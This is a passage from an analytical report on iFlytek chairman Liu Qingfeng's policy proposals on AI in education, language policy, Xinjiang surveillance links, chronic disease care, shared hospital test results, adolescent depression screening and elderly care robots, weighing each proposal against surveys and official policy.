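Liu's argument about opportunity is compatible with part of the criticism, because a child can gain from learning Mandarin and still lose from being denied lessons in Uyghur. Schools could teach both languages, but his suggestion, as reported, promoted only Mandarin.

iFlytek's technology can in fact serve either aim. Besides the learning platform, the company developed software that converts between spoken Uyghur and Chinese, which lets people go on using their own language. Kahar Kadir, a manager at iFlytek who was born in Turpan in Xinjiang, told Xinmin Weekly that some of his childhood friends still spoke Mandarin poorly and that such tools would make life easier for many people. To cope with southern accents, his team collected recordings of local speech with the help of officials stationed in villages. Those officials, along with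 doctors posted from other provinces, were among the main users outside education.

The involvement of village officials is a problem. Human Rights Watch has documented how such officials visit households and gather information on them, and it would be unlikely to regard a villager's agreement to be recorded as free. Software that can transcribe southern Uyghur for a doctor can also transcribe it for the police, though this does not prove that the police used this product.

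Human Rights Watch provided more direct evidence about iFlytek's dealings with the police. It reported in 2017 that the company had supplied police in Xinjiang and Anhui with systems for collecting voice patterns, which can identify a speaker on a recorded call. In October 2019, the US Commerce Department added iFlytek and 27 other Chinese companies and government bodies to its Entity List, saying they were implicated in repression, mass arbitrary detention and high-tech surveillance of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. The department did not set out what each company had done, so the listing by itself adds little to the evidence about iFlytek.

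iFlytek replied that the listing would not seriously affect its business and that it owned its core technology. China's foreign ministry denied that there were human rights abuses in Xinjiang and accused the United States of interfering in China's internal affairs. Neither reply deals with the voice-pattern systems.

The company seems to have been right in the short run, at least about its business. In its note on the company's 2020 results, the broker estimated that the epidemic and the Entity List together cost the company 100 to 200 million yuan that year, compared with a profit of 1.36 billion yuan.

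In his remarks to Xinhua, Liu justified research support by the need to detect diseases and did not cite the sanctions as a reason for more funding. His 2021 suggestion on chips and basic software may be linked to the sanctions, but this is an inference from its timing and subject.

### School policy in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the Chinese government had made digital education a priority across many ministries. That April, nine departments issued an opinion on speeding up digital education, and Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) made the opinion required reading for its staff and students. The Chinese Ministry of Education issued a broader document, the *"AI + Education" Action Plan*, with four other bodies, including the science ministry and the national planning agency.

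The plan shares Liu's general aim of using AI throughout education, but goes well beyond what he is known to have requested in 2020–2022. Under the plan, AI would help decide where to build schools and which subjects universities should offer, and AI agents would speed up scientific research. According to the summary accompanying CSET's translation, the plan is also meant to make classroom surveillance of teachers and pupils more effective.

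Over the same years, Liu's own requests shifted from equipment to the curriculum. In March 2025, he wanted AI skills added to the national curriculum standards and the requirements of the university entrance exam changed (Science and Technology Daily, 2025). He argued partly that the European Union and the United States had already made general AI education compulsory in schools. This is at best an overstatement for the United States, where states and local school districts decide what pupils must study. A year later, Liu spoke to 郑 and 杨 about training people who combine AI with knowledge of another field.

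The change to the entrance exam could matter more than supplying tablets. Chinese schools teach what the exam tests, so new requirements would reach classrooms outside the demonstration zones. They could also give pupils more to cram, adding to the burden that Liu set out to reduce in 2020.

Language policy has also stayed close to what Liu requested. A revised law on the national common language took effect in January 2026. In the Chinese Ministry of Education's *教育部等九部门关于开展2026年国家通用语言文字推广普及宣传周的通知* (2026), a notice about that year's Mandarin promotion week, nine departments tied the spread of Mandarin to a shared national identity, as Liu had done in 2022. The Party had already written the goal of a shared national identity into its constitution in 2017, so the policy more likely influenced Liu than the reverse.

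Some people who want more AI in schools now also have doubts about it. In March 2026 Xu Kun, the president of Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and a CPPCC member, praised AI for letting teaching follow each pupil's progress, the same argument Liu made in 2020. But Xu also warned of "intellectual laziness", according to Xinhua's *CPPCC member warns against 'intellectual laziness' as AI reshapes education* (2026). An inspector who measures only hours of homework couldn't distinguish a tool that removes pointless repetition from one that writes pupils' essays, and would count both as a success because both reduce the workload.

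Fitting lessons to each pupil also requires a detailed record of what every child gets wrong. In 2020, Zhu Yongxin asked for legal standards on how schools collect and analyse such information, and for stronger privacy protection. These protections matter more once the government also wants AI used to monitor classrooms, because a record that a school started for choosing a child's exercises can later be used to judge the child or the teacher.

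## Health, elderly care and the digital economy: the case from surveys and social need

In 2020, Liu argued that AI could help to end poverty by improving access to teachers and doctors and by creating jobs. His later suggestions on hospitals, depression and old age also aim to spread scarce expertise, but they have little to do with jobs. Most of them start from a need that hardly anyone disputes.

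### Poverty, jobs and productivity

Liu's examples of better access were remote schools in Yunnan, Guizhou and Sichuan and rural clinics with diagnostic software, according to the South China Morning Post. He also said that iFlytek provided free services to disabled people more than 50 million times a day. The report with that figure mentioned software that reads text aloud for blind people and transcribes speech for people with hearing loss. These tools are probably the best part of his case, because the benefit to a blind person who can now read a letter is clear without a controlled study.

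The argument about jobs is weaker. Data labellers mark up recordings or images so that an AI system can learn from them, and Liu said that the work gave people in Guizhou a "stable income". His reported remarks don't include the number of workers or their wages. Critics called such work repetitive, but a dull indoor job may still be better than the alternatives in a poor county. The bigger problem is that the work may not last. Companies pay people to label data because their software can't yet do it well enough, so every improvement in the software threatens some of the work. The newspaper also reported wider fears of automation. iFlytek's calling robots, for example, could replace call-centre workers even as data labelling creates other jobs.

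Some academics, including Chinese ones, doubted that AI would make the country richer. They cited the Solow paradox, named after the American economist Robert Solow, who noticed in the 1980s that heavy spending on computers had not shown up in national productivity, or output per hour of work. A hospital that buys an AI system but treats the same number of patients with the same staff has spent more on technology without becoming more productive.

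The paradox no longer held in its original form once American productivity growth picked up in the later 1990s, after companies had spent years reorganising their work around computers. So in 2020 it was a better reason to expect delays than failure. It also only partly applies to Liu's argument, because a better diagnosis helps a villager even if national productivity stays flat. But a poor county that buys the software has less money to spend on nurses.

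In 2021 Liu predicted that AI would enter every industry "like water and electricity" within five to ten years. 中国贸易报 printed the prediction beside figures from the consultancy iiMedia, which put China's core AI market at more than 150 billion yuan in 2020 and expected it to exceed 400 billion by 2025. These figures measure what customers spend on AI, so they don't answer Solow's question about what customers get for that spending.

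In the same article, the China Association for Promoting Democracy, one of the country's minor parties, warned that companies tended to treat the data they collected as private property and that users had few ways to defend their rights. It asked for a law on AI and for companies to anonymise data before using it.

Liu was equally optimistic in his 2022 suggestion on translated 5G video calls, promising a barrier-free "Tower of Babel" for mankind. The reported argument for it was that China could be first, rather than that many people needed such calls. None of his eight suggestions that year dealt with online government services such as permits or benefits.

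### Chronic disease

High blood pressure and diabetes require years of regular checks and changes of medicine, which are hard for a village doctor with hundreds of patients to provide. In 2022 Liu suggested speeding up the use of AI for this work, according to a summary in 中国科大报. He expected family doctors to do more, patients to get more personal care, and county hospitals to put less strain on public insurance funds. Zhang reported that Liu wanted other provinces to copy Anhui's work in primary care.

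*Smart Devices Revolutionize Chronic Disease Management in China* (Yang, 2026) describes such a system in Helan, a county in Ningxia. A patient takes his blood pressure at home, and the monitor sends the reading to an AI platform. The village doctor and family physician follow the trend there and adjust the treatment. One man who used to visit the clinic every week after a heart operation now needs far fewer trips. In Dongtai, in Jiangsu province, a platform links 437 medical institutions. One centre checks more than 20,000 prescriptions a day for wrong doses and dangerous drug combinations.

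The tools are convenient, and software is well suited to checking prescriptions because many of the rules are known. According to Yang, the checks raised the share of prescriptions that met the rules to 96%, but the article does not give the earlier share. It also does not report how many patients in either place now have their blood pressure under control, which is what prevents strokes. A conscientious nurse using a spreadsheet to track readings from home monitors might achieve many of the same results.

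Liu's argument about insurance funds also depends on timing. Better monitoring finds people who need treatment but aren't getting it, so spending on medicines is likely to rise first. The savings come years later, if fewer people end up in hospital.

Chinese hospitals had plenty of AI by 2025, but 庄, 陈 and colleagues (2025) described its use as exploratory and shallow in their survey, *2025中国医院AI应用现状与发展需求调研*. They listed data security and unclear legal liability among the obstacles. That same year Liu Zhongjun, a surgeon and NPC deputy, told People's Daily that medicine tolerates very few errors. He wanted AI to be tested more fully before it entered treatment, and a doctor to check its use. Liu Qingfeng nevertheless went further in 2026 and asked for AI services to be added to the basic public health programme.

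### Repeated tests and the missing survey

Patients in China who change hospitals often have to repeat recent scans and blood tests. In 2022 Liu proposed that hospitals accept each other's results, a practice Chinese officials call mutual recognition. He expected this to make better use of regional resources, improve the reading of scans, protect patients and stop insurers from paying twice. He cited a survey in which 73% of respondents had repeated examinations at different hospitals and 70.1% hoped for mutual recognition.

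Zhang reports the survey without naming the pollster or giving the date, sample size or sampling method. A random sample of 1,000 people would put the true figure within about three percentage points of 73%, but a sample of 100,000 people recruited in hospital waiting rooms could still be far off, because people who see many doctors have had more chances to repeat a test. The wording of the question also affects the result, since "Have you ever repeated a test?" will get many more positive answers than the same question about the past year.

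Even with a perfect survey, we would not know how many of the repeat tests were wasteful, because a patient with pneumonia, for example, may need a second scan when the first is out of date. We would also learn nothing about AI, since people can want hospitals to share results without having any view on the software.

The national government had in fact just acted. Four agencies announced rules on 18 February 2022, and these took effect on 1 March, four days before the NPC session opened. If an existing result meets the conditions and the patient's needs, staff may not repeat the test. Chongqing Keji Bao (2022) listed six exceptions:

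- The patient's condition has changed, or the old result doesn't fit the symptoms.
- The result is of a kind that changes quickly as the disease develops.
- The test is especially important for diagnosis or treatment.
- The patient is in an emergency.
- The test is for a legal or disability assessment.
- There is some other real need to repeat it.

The receiving doctor decides whether to accept test results from another hospital. Guo (2022) reported in *China to Allow Test Results to Be Recognized Across Medical Institutions* that accepting outside results would not reduce a hospital's insurance budget. Anhui had its own plan from January 2022, covering 119 tests, according to an article that the Ningguo city government (2022) republished. Liu was therefore asking the state to carry out a policy it had already adopted, which was a sensible request for a deputy to make but a much smaller one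 than the headlines implied.

The health ministry had first told hospitals to accept each other's results in 2006. The newspaper 健康报 (2024), in a history of the policy, explained why adoption took so long. Laboratories differed in quality, and doctors did not trust results from elsewhere. Hospitals lost income when they accepted outside results instead of repeating tests. It was also unclear who would be liable if a doctor relied on another hospital's scan and the patient came to harm. At some hospitals, connections were so slow that images took three or four minutes to open, and doctors lost patience.

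Zhejiang province made good progress on these problems by fairly ordinary methods, according to the newspaper. Experts went through more than 600,000 past records and picked 273 common and reliable tests, which covered over 80% of patients. They gave each test a single code so every hospital's computer would recognise it. The software showed doctors only the earlier results that matched the test they were ordering, and let them accept several with one click. At Zhejiang Provincial People's Hospital, savings reached 11.07 million yuan in the first ten weeks. In Mianyang, a city in Sichuan, doctors get 10 yuan for each outside result they accept.

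AI might help a little, for example by checking whether a scan is sharp enough to use. But the 2022 rules cover only images and data, not the first doctor's diagnosis, so software that helps a small hospital write better diagnoses would do little to make other hospitals accept its scans.

Progress since then has been considerable. Guiyang Evening News (2024) reported that seven departments set new targets in November 2024: more than 200 shared tests within each city by the end of 2025, more than 300 within each province by 2027, and recognition of common tests across regions by 2030. Beijing's health commission (2025) now lists 606 shared tests. Diao (2025) reported that 24 provinces, including Anhui, had installed the national insurance administration's image-sharing system by November 2025. In Jingzhou, a city in Hubei, a platform covering 434 tests had saved money for nearly 200,000 patients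 by August 2025, according to CGTN (2026).

Some time after the 2022 rules came in, reporters for the news site Huanqiu spoke to dozens of patients in several provinces and found that hospitals still often asked for repeat tests. One man in Beijing had two lung scans within a week, with identical results. Because listing a test as shared does not guarantee that doctors will accept the result, the share of outside results they accept would be a better measure of progress than the length of the list.

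### Screening every pupil for depression

Liu's most ambitious health proposal was to screen every primary and secondary school pupil in China for depression. The education ministry would first write a plan for mental health education, then work with the National Health Commission to build one platform for psychological services and another for AI screening. Public insurance would include depression and counselling in its outpatient cover for chronic conditions, so that families could claim for repeated visits. Liu's reason was that depression in young people often recurs and often causes disability.

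The need is well documented. At the same Two Sessions, Yu Minhong, a CPPCC member and the head of the education company New Oriental, cited a national report that found signs of depression in 24.6% of adolescents in 2020 and major depression in 7.4% (Global Times, *Educators call for more attention to the prevention and treatment of depression*, 2022). The figures for 2009 were almost the same, so the problem was not new. *2015—2024年我国儿童青少年抑郁症状患病率的Meta分析* (Feng and Wang, 2025) combined 53 studies of 314,867 children and adolescents and estimated the rate of depressive symptoms at 23.3% overall and 29.5% in rural schools.

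Reporting symptoms of depression on a questionnaire is different from having the illness. In *1990—2021年中国10~24岁青少年抑郁疾病负担及归因危险因素分析*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a global disease database to estimate that 2.96 million Chinese people aged 10 to 24, about 1.3% of the age group, had depression in 2021. Estimates like this can be too low because many young people never see a doctor, but the gap between this figure and the questionnaire results is very large.

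It also largely decides how many alarms would be false, the same problem that epidemic warnings have. Take a school of 1,000 pupils and an invented test that flags 85% of those with depression and correctly clears 85% of the others:

| Pupils who have depression | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (1.3%) | 11 | 148 | 7% |
| 74 (7.4%) | 63 | 139 | 31% |

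Either way, most of the flagged pupils would not have the illness. Some of them would still be unhappy enough to benefit from talking to a counsellor, but a false alarm can frighten parents and leave a child with a label that may be hard to lose.

In *Depression and Suicide Risk in Children and Adolescents* (2022), the USPSTF, an independent American panel that reviews preventive medicine, recommended screening for depression at ages 12 to 18. It found too little evidence to weigh the benefits against the harms for children aged 11 or younger. Liu's plan included primary schools, where most children are that young, so the recommendation supports only the part of his plan that covers older students. It also concerns screening in general and doesn't show that AI would do it well.

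In *人工智能辅助下的心理健康新型测评*, a review of AI in mental health assessment, 姜, 田 and colleagues (2022) thought that AI could miss fewer cases and make mass screening more efficient, but they described the field as at an early stage and its results as hard to explain. 谢, 郑 and colleagues (2026), in *大模型在抑郁症筛查与诊断中的应用*, found clear advantages in large AI models for early screening. They still listed bias, invented answers, privacy and trouble telling depression from other conditions as open problems. Psychiatrists also find it difficult to tell these conditions apart. In *青少年抑郁障碍*, 从 (2026) wrote that depression in adolescents starts unnoticed and often comes with other disorders.

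Liu's reported suggestion does not mention consent. A pupil can hardly refuse a test that the whole class is taking, but one who fears the result can give falsely cheerful answers. Some of the newer methods that 姜 and colleagues reviewed use online behaviour or data from wearable devices, which are harder to fake. Consent matters more with these methods because the child may not know that an assessment is taking place. Chinese law normally requires a parent's consent to process the data of a child under 14, but a national programme might be able to use the law's exceptions for public duties. Schools would also need firm rules on who sees the results, because a pupil who thinks that a teacher or a future employer might see them has a good reason to hide the illness.

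It is also unclear who would treat the children. The school in the table has to follow up 159 to 202 pupils. At one hour each, this would take one specialist four or five weeks of full-time work before any treatment starts. In a policy paper for Suzhou's city government, 方 和 储 (2022) reported that the number of outpatients at the city's psychological clinic for the young had grown about threefold in five years. They listed difficult referrals and a mismatch between demand and professional staff among the problems to solve. Suzhou is one of China's richest cities, and a poor county is likely to have fewer specialists.

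The insurance half of the suggestion is better because it would help children whose families already know they are ill but can't afford years of visits, and it needs no AI. Steady insurance payments also give hospitals a reason to hire and train psychiatrists, though they don't directly increase the supply. Screening could follow, starting with pupils aged 12 and over in districts where a flagged child can see someone within a few weeks. Yu's proposals for less homework and tutoring, better training for teachers in recognising problems, and support from charities would also reduce the dependence on specialists.

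### Old age

In 2021 Liu told Xinhua that AI had great potential to help older people cross the digital divide, the gap between those who can use new technology and those who can't. The epidemic had widened this gap, since many places required people to show a health code on a smartphone to enter. By the end of 2024 China had 310 million people aged 60 or over, 22% of the population, according to CAOSS (2025), a Chinese social-security association.

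Speech recognition, iFlytek's main strength, is an obvious way to help people who can't type or read small print. But Liu Meilin, a geriatrician and CPPCC member, found that while some older people preferred to speak to a device, others with good eyesight would rather use an app themselves. She told an interviewer, in an article republished by Peking University Health Science Center (2025), that speech recognition still needed to become more accurate and that companies should spend more on research. The government had already taken a broader approach in 2020, when it told officials to improve digital services for older people and keep the traditional ones as well. Staffed counters also help people who struggle to use digital services.

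In 2022 Liu called for robots for rehabilitation and safety monitoring to move quickly from the laboratory to the market, and for a special research project on companion robots. He also asked for cultural and fitness services to admit older people based on their health instead of their age, a sensible and inexpensive proposal that does not involve AI.

Liu's plan for robots closely resembled iFlytek's own. Huanqiu's *科大讯飞宣布启动“讯飞超脑2030计划”* reported that the company had announced a programme to put a robot in every home a month before the session. iFlytek already had a prototype of an exoskeleton, a powered frame worn on the body, for rehabilitation. By 2025 it planned to have a version that would help frail people walk on their own, and by 2030 it planned to have companion robots. Liu asked for help selling exoskeletons, which were nearly ready, and for research on companion robots.

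Whether robots relieve the shortage of care workers depends on which tasks they take over. A sensor that detects falls can spare a nurse some night rounds, and an exoskeleton can let someone walk to the bathroom without a care worker's help. Companion robots may relieve loneliness, but they don't wash, feed or lift anyone, so they may leave nurses as busy as before. China Daily nevertheless reported that they could solve the shortage of skilled nursing staff. Monitoring also reduces privacy, because a camera that detects falls can capture everything else that happens in the bedroom.

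The national plan for elderly care, which the State Council published shortly before the session, relied more on buildings and people. Fujian Health News (2022) reported its targets for 2025: more than nine million beds, 55% of care-home beds equipped for nursing, and a care centre in 60% of townships and urban subdistricts. The plan also had programmes to train staff and to help older people with technology. Training carers is slower than introducing Liu's robots was supposed to be, but a trained carer can do all the necessary tasks.

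An ageing country also needs more children. Liu's suggestion on the costs of raising them, aimed at employers and young couples, called for economic incentives to protect women's careers and make companies more willing to support parents.

Liu Meilin's 2025 account suggests that the shortage outlasted the plan. She described community care as still incomplete and monotonous. Long-term care insurance, which would help families pay for human carers, was still being trialled.
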